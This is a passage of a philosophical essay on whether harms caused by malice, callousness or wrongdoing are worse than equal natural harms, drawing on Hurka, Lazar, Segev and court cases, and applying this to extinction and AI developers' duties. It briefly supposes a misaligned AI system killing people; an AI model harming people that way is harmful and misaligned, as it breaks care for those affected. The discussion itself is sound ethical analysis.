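A hedonist can answer that the enjoyment is tiny beside the death, and that we should discourage sadism because sadists go on to hurt people. That is a good reason to discourage it, but it doesn't explain why most people think a dying torturer's pleasure in hurting his last victim makes things worse.

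Other welfarists think people's lives go well when they get what they want. Hurka gives the example of a man who wants his co-workers' respect and wrongly believes he has it, while they ridicule him behind his back. On this view, his life can be worse for it even if he never finds out. Murder can also be worse for the walker than lightning, if she strongly wanted not to die at another person's hands. But then the difference is in how much she loses, and someone with a horror of lightning would lose more from the lightning.

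### Attitudes that are bad in themselves

In the early twentieth century, G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross held that some attitudes are good or bad in themselves, apart from what they lead to. Hurka developed this view in his book *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) and summarized it in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (2010). On this view, virtue is an attitude that fits the value of its object, and vice is one that clashes with it. Because pain is bad, wanting another person's pain to end is virtuous and wanting it to continue is vicious.

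Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, sets out a simplified version. It starts from two basic claims, that pleasure is good and pain is evil, and adds four rules:

- Pleasure about something good is good.
- Pleasure about something evil is evil.
- Pain about something good is evil.
- Pain about something evil is good.

The rules can apply to their own results. If pleasure in a stranger's pain is evil, then a friend's pleasure in that pleasure is evil too. The same rules apply to desiring or pursuing something as to enjoying it.

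Hurka holds that malicious pleasure is good as pleasure and evil as malice, and that the evil is usually greater. He allows exceptions, such as a hearty laugh at someone's slight embarrassment. Hiller finds it odd for one state to be both good and evil, and he proposes that the basic claim that pleasure is good shouldn't apply to pleasure in other people's pleasures or pains. On his version, the killer's enjoyment has no good side. On both versions, the shooting of one walker is worse than the lightning strike that kills the other, because it adds a vicious attitude to a death.

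How much worse malice or indifference makes a harm depends on how these attitudes compare with other goods and evils. Ross thought that virtue outranks any amount of pleasure. A parallel view about vice would make one spiteful killing worse than any number of deaths by lightning, so a government should let an earthquake destroy a city if that were the only way to prevent the killing. Hurka rejects such rankings. He points out that if virtue always outranked pleasure and pain, a virtuous person in constant agony would have an overwhelmingly good life, and would be worse off if he were slightly less virtuous and felt ecstasy instead.

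*Virtue is a Great Moral Good* rejects his more modest view of virtue and defends the Aristotelian position that virtue has a different kind of value from good states of affairs, and in some sense a greater one. Anyone who extends that position to vice may refuse to say that malice is some number of times as bad as a death.

### Hurka's comparative principle

Hurka proposes that an attitude always has less value than the particular thing it is directed at. Compassion for a man's pain is good, but it can't be as good as the pain is bad. Otherwise, it could be better for him to suffer and receive compassion than not to suffer at all.

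*Value Theory* states this principle for virtue. *simpler view* (2008), an unsigned blog post about Hurka's work, gives a wider version that also covers evil, on which an attitude to something is always less good or evil than the thing itself. *simpler view* presents one consequence as unwelcome. If someone spends hours looking for a gift that a friend will love, her care can't be worth more than the pleasure the gift produces. This is a real objection to the principle, though perhaps not a decisive one. Most people would be sorry if the friend hated the gift, and few would think the careful search had more than made up for it.

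Hurka's reason for the principle doesn't directly apply to malice, so the wider version needs its own support. His reason is that if compassion could outweigh pain, we would have a reason to welcome the pain. But a murder and the hatred behind it are both bad, so the hatred, however bad it is, gives us no reason to welcome the murder.

Two examples suggest that a malicious attitude matters less than the good or harm it is directed at. Suppose a bigot is pained by his neighbour's happiness. If his attitude could be worse than the happiness is good, it might be better for the neighbour not to be happy, just because the bigot resents it. Or suppose a prisoner spends an evening wishing that a stranger would die, with no power to bring it about. If his wish could be worse than an actual death, we might have to prefer someone's accidental death to his spending the evening this way, which hardly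 anyone would accept.

### How much one killer's malice can add

Suppose the deaths of 1,000 people have a disvalue of 1,000, and one man kills them all out of malice. By the wider principle, his malice towards those deaths adds less than 1,000, so the massacre has a total disvalue below 2,000. The same deaths in an earthquake would have a disvalue of 1,000, so the cause weight for a single malicious killer is below 2.

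This limit is an inference from Hurka's principle that he does not draw himself. If it is right, one killer's malice can never justify saving 1,000 people from him instead of 2,000 people from an earthquake. The weight may be well below the limit. Hurka gives the example of an attitude with half the value of its object, which would make the weight 1.5.

The calculation assumes that the values of the deaths and of the malice add up. Moore's principle of organic unities holds that a whole can be better or worse than the sum of its parts. Someone who accepts it could say that a successful murder is worse than a death plus a hateful wish, because the wish came true. The comparative principle doesn't determine how large that extra badness could be.

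A killer may also take pleasure in his own malice, which is a further vice. If each attitude has half the disvalue of its object, the malice adds 500 to the harm's 1,000, the pleasure in it adds 250, and any further layers bring the total closer to 2,000 without reaching it. If the fraction is nine tenths, the first two layers bring the total to 1,000 + 900 + 810 = 2,710. The limit of 2 therefore applies to simple malice and may not hold when further layers are added.

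People also often want to cause more harm than they manage to. Suppose a man plants a bomb to kill 1,000 people and it kills only one. His malice was directed at all 1,000 deaths, so it could be far worse than the one death that occurred. But he would have had the same malice even if the bomb had killed nobody.

Guards who stop a man from planting a bomb save lives and prevent his pleasure in the deaths, and perhaps some of his efforts to cause them, but they may leave him hating the same people as much as before. On Hurka's account, then, the weight for malice should be lower when judging what the guards prevent than when judging the whole massacre, and it could be close to 1. A programme that kept him from becoming hateful would prevent more of the evil.

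### When many people share the attitude

Large massacres usually involve many people. Suppose each of *n* people has an attitude whose disvalue is a fraction *f* of the disvalue of the deaths. If all these attitudes count in full, then:

*cause weight = 1 + n × f*

If *f* is one tenth, the weight is 1.5 with five killers, 2 with ten, and 101 with a thousand. The malice in a genocide with many killers could then be far worse than the deaths.

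But simple addition leads to strange results. Suppose a million people watch a film of one man's murder and enjoy it, and each viewer's attitude is only a thousandth as bad as his death. Together, their attitudes are as bad as 1,000 more deaths. We would then have a reason to let 900 people drown if that were the only way to stop the broadcast.

Compassion leads to the same difficulty. If enough people pitied one man's pain, their pity would together outweigh it, and it would be better that he suffer. Hurka finds this unacceptable for one person's compassion, and it seems no more acceptable for a million people's. One solution is to count each further attitude for less, so that together they never outweigh their object. The limit of 2 would then apply to groups as well. The main argument for this solution is that simple addition gives absurd answers, which is the kind of argument Hurka relies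 on.

The example of the viewers also shows that Hurka's account gives weight to people's attitudes toward a harm, not to its cause. If the same million people enjoyed a film of a man struck by lightning, their pleasure would also be vicious, and by Hurka's rules it would add to the badness of a purely natural death.

### Callousness compared with malice

Most people who cause great harm don't want the harm for its own sake. Hurka's *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (2001) divides vices into three groups. Malice is a pure vice, because the malicious person loves an evil or hates a good. Callousness is a vice of indifference, because the callous person has no attitude where he should have one. Selfishness is a vice of disproportion, because the selfish person cares about others but far too much about himself by comparison.

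Hatred of something is worse than indifference to it, and indifference is worse than caring about it too little. So if malice adds as much badness to 1,000 deaths as 500 more deaths would, callousness adds less than that. A cause weight for indifference should therefore be lower than one for malice, although the claim that human dangers come first usually mentions the two together.

But the size of the harm that a person is malicious or indifferent about matters too. Hurka says that Eichmann cared more about promotion in the SS than about the suffering of millions of Jews. He classes this as a vice of disproportion, the mildest of his three groups of vices, but an immense one because of what Eichmann was ignoring. Indifference to a million deaths can therefore be much worse than malice towards one person. Its badness is still small compared with that of the deaths themselves, and the cause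 weight is based on that comparison.

Indifference is also more common than malice, and it accompanies every kind of disaster. Few people hate the victims of a distant earthquake, but millions may not care about them. If indifference makes a death worse, it makes many deaths from natural causes worse too, such as that of a child who dies of malaria while rich countries ignore the disease. A planner who gives extra weight to deaths involving indifference would have to include hers.

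The same reasoning applies to AI. If a misaligned system kills 1,000 people after its developers ignored clear warnings, their callousness makes the deaths worse, just as a user's callousness would if he had directed the system. If the system's own disregard for people is a form of callousness, the comparative principle also limits how much worse that can make the deaths.

### Disrespect as a separate wrong

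Lazar gives a different reason for thinking a murder worse than a death by lightning. He uses "injury" for a breach of a duty that the victim has a right to have fulfilled. An injury consists of a harm, which is the setback to the victim's interests, and a wrong, which is the disrespect for her standing as an equal.

A person can harm someone without disrespecting them. A boxer who knocks out his opponent in a legal match doesn't disrespect him, because the opponent gave up his right not to be hit. In another of Lazar's examples, a woman in the Alps calls out to a friend, and the sound starts an avalanche that hurts someone. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, she has harmed the victim without wronging him. The same would be true of a careful AI developer whose system did damage that nobody could have foreseen.

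Harm and disrespect vary separately. Lazar thinks an attacker who breaks one man's nose and only bruises another's cheek disrespects both men equally, although he harms the first more. Injuring someone deliberately does no more harm than causing the same injury carelessly, but it is more disrespectful. Even carelessness shows some disrespect, because the careless person chose to do something he could have foreseen would hurt someone.

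If this is right, disrespect should be added to the harm for each victim, not represented by a single cause weight that multiplies every harm by the same amount. Suppose the bruise has a harm of 1, the broken nose a harm of 10, and each punch a disrespect of 5. The totals are then 6 for the bruise and 15 for the nose, so disrespect makes the bruise six times as bad but the broken nose only 1.5 times as bad.

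Lazar would object to putting disrespect and harm on one scale. He finds it hard to sustain the view that disrespect is just another harm to the victim. A woman with very low self-esteem may not mind an attack because she believes she deserves to suffer, but her attacker disrespects her as much as he would anyone else. And if disrespect could be weighed against ordinary benefits, slightly amusing a large enough crowd could justify violating someone's right to bodily integrity.

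Lazar also denies that violations of rights are simply bad events to minimise. In the film *Minority Report*, a police unit prevents thousands of murders by using three people who can foresee them. To obtain one of the three, the unit's founder had to murder her mother. If murders were only bad events to minimise, he would have been right to do it. Lazar thinks the founder was wrong, but admits that neither side can do much more here than assert its view.

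His argument shows that we may not commit one murder to prevent thousands, but not that thousands of murders are no worse than one. A police chief who can send her only car to stop either one murder or two should surely stop two, and she violates nobody's rights by doing so. Violations can therefore count when we decide what to prevent, even though preventing them doesn't justify committing one. Lazar himself says that we need to understand what is bad about injuries to decide how much effort to put into preventing them.

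Disrespect also explains the value of prevention better than malice does. Guards who stop a bomber may not remove his hatred, but they prevent the violation, because an injury requires actual harm. So Lazar's account supports giving some extra weight to preventing murders, on top of any stronger duty people may have to prevent wrongs. But it provides no way to work out how many deaths by lightning would be as bad as one murder.

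### The victim's point of view

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to moral distinctions that don't matter to the victim in the right way, mainly the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Suppose Maria can save her own life only by running over a man called Wilfred or, in a second case, only by leaving him to die. Many people think she must give up her life in the first case but not in the second.

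Carlsmith supposes that Wilfred doesn't care whether he is killed or allowed to die. He minds losing his life, his family and everything else he loves. Spending money to ensure that a bystander allows his death rather than causes it would leave him no better off, and the money would do more good if it went to his children. Carlsmith asks why Maria should have to die for Wilfred's sake over a difference that doesn't matter to him.

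He considers whether the difference might matter to Maria instead, and he can't find a plausible reason why it would. He thinks that if the difference were a bare fact about rights that matters to nobody, morality would be alien to the people who are supposed to obey it. But he accepts practical reasons for the distinction, such as the benefits of living among people who follow a rule against killing. He thinks his objection also applies to the distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it.

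That last distinction is close to the one between malice and callousness. A victim of a poisoned river may have little reason to care whether the factory owner wanted her dead or only wanted to save money. The objection is weaker when we compare malice with lightning, because people do care about being hated. A father might well rather be killed by a storm than by his son, even if both deaths were painless. But few people would give up ten years of life to make sure nobody hated them when they died.

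Hurka can reply that malice can be bad without being bad for the victim. Carlsmith asks only that a distinction reflect something that somebody has reason to care about, and anyone might have reason to want less hatred in the world. Lazar can reply that the victim has reason to mind disrespect, even if she doesn't actually mind it. Carlsmith anticipates something like Lazar's reply and objects that it is circular. A victim may reasonably care about being wronged, but this can't explain why the act wrongs her, because it assumes that the act wrongs her. Hurka's account avoids this circularity because it explains the badness of malice by the clash between the killer's attitude and its object.

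Even so, the victims' point of view counts against a large cause weight. Suppose a town has 100,000 residents, all equally at risk, and can afford to prevent either ten murders or fourteen flood deaths. With a cause weight of 1.5, ten murders count as fifteen deaths, so the town should prevent the murders. But flood defences would lower each resident's chance of dying by 14 in 100,000, and police work by only 10 in 100,000. If murders and floods cause equal fear and suffering, every resident who mainly wants to stay alive has a reason to vote for the flood defences.

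Someone who defends giving murders extra weight can argue that a town should care about justice as well as survival. That may justify a small weight, or a rule for close cases. It is harder to justify to the residents a choice that leads to four more of them dying so that fewer of the deaths are murders.

### Extinction by massacre and by asteroid

If everyone died, the deaths would be only part of the loss. Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. The process includes the pain, fear and early deaths of the people alive at the time, and the state is the absence of people afterward. Extinction by massacre and extinction by asteroid can involve very different processes, but they lead to the same state.

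Philosophers disagree about whether the state of being extinct is bad. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) takes a contractualist view, on which an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably object to the principles that permit it. People who never come to exist can't object to anything. She concludes that causing extinction would be wrong because of the suffering, distress and early deaths it would bring to existing people, not because it would prevent future lives. Her view concerns the wrongness of acts, so an undetectable asteroid wouldn't wrong anyone, however terrible its effects.

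In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity has value for its own sake, which gives us reason to keep it going but does not require us to produce as many happy lives as possible. Others think we should add up the value of all future lives, which could make the loss of humanity enormous. Hurka notes that adding value this way has troubling results, such as ranking a vast population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one with wonderful lives.

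These views differ on how much the cause of extinction matters. Suppose the deaths of everyone alive have a disvalue of 8, one for each billion people, and the loss of the future has a disvalue of 72. Extinction by asteroid then has a disvalue of 80. If one man kills everyone because he hates the people now alive, and he never thinks about the future, his malice adds less than 8. The total is below 88, so the cause weight is below 88/80, or 1.1.

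If the killer also wants there to be no people ever again, his malice is aimed at a much larger loss. It could then add almost 80, and the cause weight could again approach 2. The weight could also approach 2 if the loss of the future counts for nothing, because the total for the asteroid would be only 8 and his malice could add almost 8 more. A large future therefore reduces the importance of the cause only when the killer isn't also trying to prevent that future out of malice.

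On Lazar's account, disrespect makes the process worse but not the state. A massacre of everyone alive would violate the rights of about eight billion people. It wouldn't violate the rights of people who never exist, since on his definition an injury requires a victim who belongs to the moral community and whose interests someone has damaged. Disrespect can therefore add a smaller share of the total harm when more of the loss lies in the future.

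The argument about the town applies to extinction too. Suppose governments could remove either a 10 in a million chance that someone will kill everyone or a 14 in a million chance that an asteroid will. With a cause weight of 1.5, the 10 in a million counts as 15, so they should prevent the massacre. But everyone now alive, and humanity as a whole, would be more likely to survive if governments dealt with the asteroid.

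## Whether preventing wrongs comes before preventing misfortunes

A night guard at an old factory is watching two screens. One shows a man creeping up behind a stranger to push him down a lift shaft. The other shows a woman walking towards a rotten floor that will collapse under her. Either fall would be fatal, and the guard has time to sound only one alarm. The two people in danger are the same age, news of either death would frighten people equally, and the man will never attack anyone else, whether or not the guard stops him.

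Even if the two deaths would be equally bad, the guard may still have a stronger duty to stop the killing.

The legal philosopher Re'em Segev, in *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, considers a choice like the guard's and finds that people disagree about it. He suggests that those who would stop the wrong may be thinking of its usual side effects, since crime tends to cause more anxiety than bad luck. He then makes the accident slightly worse, so that its victim would lose an arm and a finger while the wrongdoer's victim would lose only an arm. In this version, it seems that one should prevent the accident.

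If that is right, any extra reason to prevent wrongs is weak. Suppose losing the finger as well makes the injury 5 percent worse. Then preventing a wrong can't count for more than 1.05 times as much as preventing an equally harmful accident. A reason that small could settle the guard's choice, where everything else is equal, but it would rarely settle a real one. Someone who thinks preventing wrongs comes first whatever the numbers has to reject Segev's verdict and let the accident victim lose the finger too.

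### Why a rule against killing is not a rule to stop killers

In ordinary cases, everyone has a reason to stop a killing, because otherwise somebody will die. But the guard has that same reason to warn the woman on the rotten floor. To put stopping the killing first, he needs a further reason that comes from the wrongness of the act rather than from the death.

Many philosophers believe in deontological constraints, which are rules against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would have the best results. In a standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a man could stop it by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. This would kill the stranger but save the five. Defenders of constraints think pushing the stranger would be wrong.

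Segev adds a second person, who could offer the would-be pusher a drink that would put him to sleep. Intuitively, she should offer it, but the usual explanations of why the push is wrong don't give her a reason to.

One explanation is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The pusher would do harm, while a woman who doesn't stop him would only allow it. Another explanation is that it is wrong to intend harm, whether as an end or as a means. The woman may not intend any harm, since she may just be lazy. One could extend this rule to people who allow harm intentionally, but Segev points out that this has an odd result. She would break the rule if she stood back because she wanted the five to live, since she would intend the stranger's death as a means, but not if she stood back because she didn't care about any of them.

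A third explanation is that the pusher uses the stranger as a means without his consent. If failing to stop the push also counts as using someone, then so does seeing a man lying on the track and leaving him there, so that his body stops the trolley before it reaches the five. Segev doubts that leaving him there breaks any constraint.

These theories also give weight to good results when no constraint forbids pursuing them. The woman would break no constraint by doing nothing, and five people would live, so the theories seem to imply that she would be wrong to offer the drink. Segev's puzzle is that the people who most firmly believe the push is wrong appear to have no explanation of why anyone else should prevent it.

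Intuitions about other cases are less firm. Suppose a man turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, but only because he hates that one person. Some philosophers think his hatred makes the act wrong. Even so, few would want a bystander to stop him and let the five die. Segev mentions that the philosopher Victor Tadros sees a reason, though a weak one, to have somebody with a better motive turn the trolley instead. In this example, the man's malice has very little bearing on what a bystander should do, even if it may matter a good deal to how we judge him.

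In another of Segev's cases, a rescuer sees a man going over the edge and can't tell whether the attacker is still pushing him or has just finished. If she catches him during the push, she prevents a wrong, but a moment later she would only prevent a death, because the wrong would already be complete. The timing would be important if there were a strong reason to prevent wrongs as such, yet it isn't obvious that she needs to know whether the push is over.

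### Attempts to supply the missing reason

A simple solution is to tell everyone to minimise violations of constraints, whoever commits them. The woman would then have a reason to stop the pusher. But people would also have a reason to commit one murder to prevent two, which most defenders of constraints, including Lazar, reject.

Perhaps, instead, the stranger's right against being pushed includes a right to other people's protection. Segev objects that this mostly restates the puzzle. The stranger may be entitled to fight back, since we don't expect people to give up their own lives for five others, but that doesn't show that a third person must take his side against the five.

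Another suggestion is that we should help people keep a clean moral record. This would explain why it seems better to talk someone out of a wrong than to lock him in a room until he can no longer commit it. However, if a gangster forced the man to push the stranger, the man's record would suffer much less, but we would still want to stop him just as much.

Segev leaves the puzzle open. He allows that there may be a reason to prevent such wrongs that nobody has yet explained. He also suggests that the difficulty might be evidence against constraints altogether, because consequentialists don't face it. They think an act is wrong because of its results, which are also the reason to prevent it.

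The philosopher Andreas Mogensen takes a firmer position in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?* (*Utilitas*, 2016). An optimific wrong is an act that is wrong even though it has the best consequences, like the push from the bridge. Mogensen argues that if the difference between acting and letting things happen matters morally, there is a plausible case that we may let other people commit such wrongs. Rejecting this requires believing that every wrong act gives us some reason to prevent it beyond preventing harm to its victims. He thinks it would be a mistake to value the prevention of wrongs in that way.

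Harmless wrongs support his view. Suppose a man is about to break a promise that nobody remembers or cares about. If its wrongness alone gave us a reason to stop him, then enough broken promises of this kind would add up to a reason to leave someone with a broken leg by the road while we prevented them. One could reply that the reason exists but is too weak to add up to much, or that it applies only to serious wrongs. The second reply is more plausible, but it needs to explain why the wrongness of a murder should matter to bystanders when the wrongness of a broken promise does not. Lazar's account of injury, on which an attacker's disrespect for the victim matters in addition to the harm, might provide an explanation.

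The guard may also have a special duty to stop attacks because the factory owners hired him to do so. But a government has taken on the job of protecting people from accidents as well as attacks. Its duty to run a police force doesn't show that it should fund the police ahead of flood defences.

### Avoiding wrongs at the cost of lives

Some philosophers give much more weight to avoiding wrongs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many guidelines for hospitals with too few intensive-care beds favoured the patients most likely to survive. In *Rethinking the Ethics of Pandemic Rationing*, Miller Tate (2022) thinks this wrongs the other patients, because they have just as great an interest in surviving and the policy gives them no chance at all. He would use a lottery that gives every patient the same chance and makes that chance as high as possible.

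This policy can save many fewer lives. Suppose that on a hundred occasions a hospital has one free bed and two patients who will die without it. Each time, one patient has an 80 percent chance of surviving with treatment and the other has 40 percent. If the hospital always treats the patient with the better chance, about 80 people will survive. If it tosses a coin each time, about 60 will. Miller Tate accepts that his policy would lead to extra deaths, but he argues that we should consider the possibility that avoiding wrongful harm is more important than avoiding harm as such. He compares the difference to the one between murder and natural death.

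His reasoning seems to have an implausible result when patients' odds are very unequal. He holds that any chance of survival above zero gives a patient the same interest in the bed. Suppose one patient has a 99 percent chance and the other has 1 percent. Over a hundred such cases, tossing a coin for the bed would save about 50 people, while always giving it to the patient with the better odds would save about 99. It is hard to believe that the patients with a 1 percent chance could reasonably demand the coin toss.

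Even if Miller Tate is right about hospitals, his argument gives little support to putting other people's wrongs first. He worries about policies under which the hospital itself would commit a wrong, with its doctors as the agents. The guard at the factory commits no wrong by warning the woman instead of the stranger. Miller Tate's lottery seems to require the guard to toss a coin. Both people have the same interest in surviving, and a policy of always stopping the killer would give the woman no chance, merely because her danger came from a rotten floor.

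### Four arguments for helping victims of injustice first

Another way to put wrongs first is to give priority to people who have already suffered them. For example, two patients might arrive at a clinic with the same broken leg, one because a mugger pushed him and the other because he slipped on ice. In *Defeating Wrongdoing*, Duus-Otterström and Page (2023) examine four arguments for giving priority to people like the mugging victim and conclude that three fail.

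The first argument for giving priority to preventing wrongs is that victims of unjust harm suffer more. A man who is mugged may lie awake for months, while a man who slips forgets about it. But this isn't true of every victim, and where it is, a doctor who treats the worst sufferer first already takes it into account and needs no separate rule about injustice. If the man who slipped were suffering more, she would treat him first for the same reason.

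The second is that giving priority to these victims would help prevent unjust harm in the future. It is hard to see how setting the victim's leg would discourage muggers. Making the mugger pay for it might, but then the payment would deter him, and the victim's place in the queue would make little difference. A mugger with some conscience might even feel freer to push people if he knew a doctor would see them at once.

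The third argument is that giving priority to victims of wrongdoing is good for the perpetrators. If the victim recovers, the mugger has done less lasting damage, and he may find it easier to make amends and live with himself. A wrongdoer's peace of mind can be valuable, but it would be strange to tell the man who slipped that he must wait because treating the mugging victim first would help the mugger.

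The fourth argument, which Duus-Otterström and Page accept, appeals to corrective justice, the value of putting wrongs right. They regard this value as impersonal, meaning that achieving it makes the world better even if no particular person is better off. The mugging left an injury that no one should have had to suffer at another's hands, so treating it helps to correct a wrong. Treating the other leg would help its owner just as much, but there is no wrong to correct.

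They qualify this conclusion in two ways. First, the reason can apply differently to different people, depending on their relation to the wrong. The mugger's brother, who drove him to the spot, presumably has more reason to help correct it than the doctor does. Second, other factors can outweigh the reason, including the extent of the harm. If the man who slipped might lose his leg, while the mugged man needs only a cast, the doctor can treat the man who slipped first without denying that corrective justice has value.

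This is a reason to put some victims of human wrongdoing first, but it is not much stronger than the one left after Segev's finger example. It also gives malice no special role, because a careless driver's victim has suffered an injustice too.

### Whether the argument extends to prevention

Corrective justice concerns people who have already suffered a wrong, and before the mugging there is no wrong to correct. The clinic's reason for treating the mugged man first is therefore not automatically a reason for the city to fund street patrols instead of gritting icy pavements.

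If it is bad for a wrong to go uncorrected, one could argue that corrective justice gives us an extra reason to prevent wrongs, since a wrong that never happens can't go uncorrected. This works if uncorrected wrongs are simply bad, like uncollected rubbish. But corrective justice may be more like keeping promises, which is valuable even though we don't usually think a man does the world a service by making no promises so that none will be broken. In that case, corrective justice concerns only how we respond to wrongs that have happened and gives no extra reason to prevent them.

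On this second view, the reason should be strongest where correction would be impossible. Karhu, in *Non-Compensable Harms*, observes that no one can compensate a victim who has died, and that it may be impossible to fully compensate even a living victim, such as someone who has spent most of his life in prison after a wrongful conviction. He notes that philosophers have written a great deal about the duty to compensate but very little about how it changes when full compensation is impossible. A city would then have an extra reason to spend its prevention budget on preventing murder, since murder victims can never receive what their murderers owe them.

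Extinction would leave nobody to repair a wrong and nobody to whom repair was owed. Lewinsohn (2024) writes that people commonly give victims a privileged position in forgiveness, apology and repair. If a small group killed half of humanity, survivors could at least look after the bereaved and punish the killers, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to offer or accept an apology.

People who hold the first view will say that corrective justice then has nothing to apply to, so it can't make extinction by murder worse or more urgent to prevent than extinction by asteroid. People who hold the second can say that billions of wrongs would remain uncorrected. But this seems to add little to the loss of everyone's life, and Duus-Otterström and Page themselves accept that the size of a harm can outweigh corrective justice. A plan to prevent human extinction should therefore depend very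 little on whether the cause would leave wrongs uncorrected.

### Dangers one has created

The guard's position changes if he sawed through the floorboards himself last week as a prank. The distinction between doing and allowing harm now gives him a reason to warn the woman first, because he will have killed her if he lets her fall, but will only have allowed someone else to kill the stranger if he fails to warn him. So a person who has created a danger can have a duty to deal with it before dealing with another person's malice.

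A related principle applies after the harm has happened. Douglas (2010), in *Should Institutions Prioritize Rectification over Aid?*, starts from the common belief that people should repair harm they have wrongfully caused (rectification) before they help someone equally badly off whom they did not harm (aid). This priority has limits, since a man who has slightly damaged a billionaire's yacht should still rescue a drowning child before he pays for the repair.

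Douglas doubts most explanations of this priority. One is that neglecting one's own victim shows indifference. He imagines a reckless cyclist, Anne, who knocks Ben down just as a gust of wind knocks down Claire. Anne can help only one of them, so she helps Claire and apologises profusely to Ben. She may care about both equally, so if she has acted wrongly, indifference can't be the reason.

The idea that repairing a harm cancels the original wrong doesn't explain the priority. Returning stolen property may come close to cancelling the theft, but someone who carelessly injures a stranger and then pays for his lost earnings has still carelessly injured him. Deterrence doesn't explain the priority either. If people who hurt others had to sacrifice as much to help someone else equally badly off, they would have just as much reason to be careful.

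The explanation Douglas thinks may succeed comes from the legal theorists Tony Honoré and Stephen Perry, who argue that the outcomes of our actions belong to us. If nothing we did counted as ours, we would have no history or character of our own and would hardly be persons. On this view, Ben's injury belongs to Anne in a way that Claire's injury does not.

### What states owe for the harms they cause

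Institutions can cause harm too, and the philosopher Thomas Pogge thinks that it matters how they do it. In *Relational Conceptions of Justice* (2004), he describes six scenarios in which people lack vitamins found in certain foods. The deficiency is equally serious each time, but the institutions contribute to it differently:

1. The law forbids these people to buy the foods.
2. Shopkeepers refuse to sell to them, and the law permits this.
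3. A badly designed economy predictably leaves them too poor to buy the foods.
4. Shopkeepers refuse to sell to them illegally, but the authorities barely enforce the law.
5. A genetic defect stops them from absorbing the vitamins, and society fails to provide a treatment that exists.
6. They have damaged their own ability to absorb the vitamins, perhaps by smoking, and society again fails to provide a treatment.

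Pogge suggests that the injustice of the institutions decreases from the first scenario to the last. He orders the scenarios by how closely the institutions are involved, not by how much ill will there is. He ranks the third, in which the poverty may involve no hostility towards anyone, above the fourth, in which shopkeepers deliberately turn people away. Someone who put malice first would have to reverse these two.

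Pogge concludes that institutions should give priority to medical conditions that they substantially help to cause. He argues by analogy with individuals, who have a stronger reason to help an accident victim if they were involved in causing the accident. Douglas grants, for the sake of argument, that individuals have such a duty, but denies that we can infer anything about institutions from it.

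He gives the example of Smith and Jones, who have the same recurrent headaches. Smith's come from a toxin in the land where official discrimination forced him to live, and Jones's come from an inherited mutation. If the government takes away Jones's treatment to cure Smith because it caused Smith's condition, Jones has a reasonable complaint, because he had no more control over his genes than Smith had over the discrimination.

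Individuals who favour their own victims cause less of a problem than a state that does the same, because public institutions can help the other victims. If Anne helps Ben, an ambulance can come for Claire. If the whole system of hospitals and benefits favours the state's own victims, private people are much less likely to be able to make up the difference. Douglas also cites John Rawls's proposal for a division of labour, in which institutions keep the background conditions of society fair and individuals are then free to pursue their own aims. Different principles might therefore suit institutions and individuals.

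The argument from Honoré and Perry doesn't easily apply to a whole system of laws, courts and agencies either. A person needs to own his acts to be an agent, but such a system may not be an agent at all, and hardly anyone would value its agency for its own sake. Douglas also doesn't think we should rely much on intuition here, because children learn personal morality through years of practice with other people and get very little practice dealing with institutions such as health ministries.

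A state may still owe something special to the people it has harmed. A plausible compromise is that the state should ignore the cause of a loss until everyone has reached a decent minimum, and then compensate its own victims more fully than other people. Suppose one family loses its home because the council failed to repair a water main, and another loses its home when a river floods. The council should shelter both, in order of need, and may later owe only the first family the price of its furniture. Under this compromise, the cause would matter little to the prevention of catastrophes, because death and destitution leave people below any decent minimum.

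### A rubbish tip and a mudslide

European human rights law treats dangers that people create differently from natural ones, but the difference is smaller than a strict priority would require. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life. Two of the Court's judgments concern deaths that nobody intended.

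*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a municipal rubbish tip next to a slum in Istanbul. A 1991 report found that the tip broke regulations and exposed residents to several hazards. On 28 April 1993, methane in the tip exploded and buried nearby houses in refuse. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, 39 people died, including nine of Maşallah Öneryıldız's relatives. Öneryıldız had built his home there without permission, but the Court still held that Turkey had violated the right to life.

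*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned a natural hazard, the mudslides that regularly hit Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus. In 1999, a mudslide damaged the dam that protected the town. Over the following year, the regional authorities received four warnings that they should repair the dam or at least set up observation posts, one of which mentioned possible record losses, but they allocated no money for the work. In July 2000, mudslides struck again, and Ms Budayeva's husband was among the dead. The government called the disaster an act of God. The European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had known of the danger and had given no reason for doing nothing, and it held that Russia had violated the right to life.

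The state's duty to protect life covered both dangers, but the Court allowed states more latitude with natural ones. It accepted that authorities must choose between priorities and should not bear an impossible burden, and it gave this consideration more weight for weather events "beyond human control" than for dangerous activities of human origin. It also said that the duty's extent depends on the origin of the threat and on how far the authorities could reduce it. The Court found a violation of property rights in the Turkish case but not in the Russian one, partly because it expects states to do less to protect homes from the weather.

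Practical reasons support this latitude without assuming that the lives at stake differ in value. A city has more control over a rubbish tip, which it can close, than over a mountain. The latitude almost disappears where a natural danger is predictable and cheap to reduce, as it was in Tyrnauz.

The Court applied a stricter standard to the tip because people had created and were running something dangerous, not because anyone had acted with malice. Nobody wanted the methane to explode. The Court classed the tip with other dangerous industrial activities, whereas a system that sorted dangers by malice would have classed it with the mudslide.

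### What AI developers owe

A company that develops a powerful AI system without taking enough care is in the position of the guard who sawed through the floor. It has created a danger or made an existing one greater. Its duty to protect people from that danger is part of its own duty not to harm people or expose them to unreasonable risks, and does not depend on any general reason to prevent wrongs or misfortunes.

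Misalignment is the simpler case. If a misaligned system kills people, its developers' product has done the harm, as when a badly maintained boiler explodes. Even if a responsibility gap prevents us from blaming the developers afterwards, they have a duty to test and contain the system beforehand.

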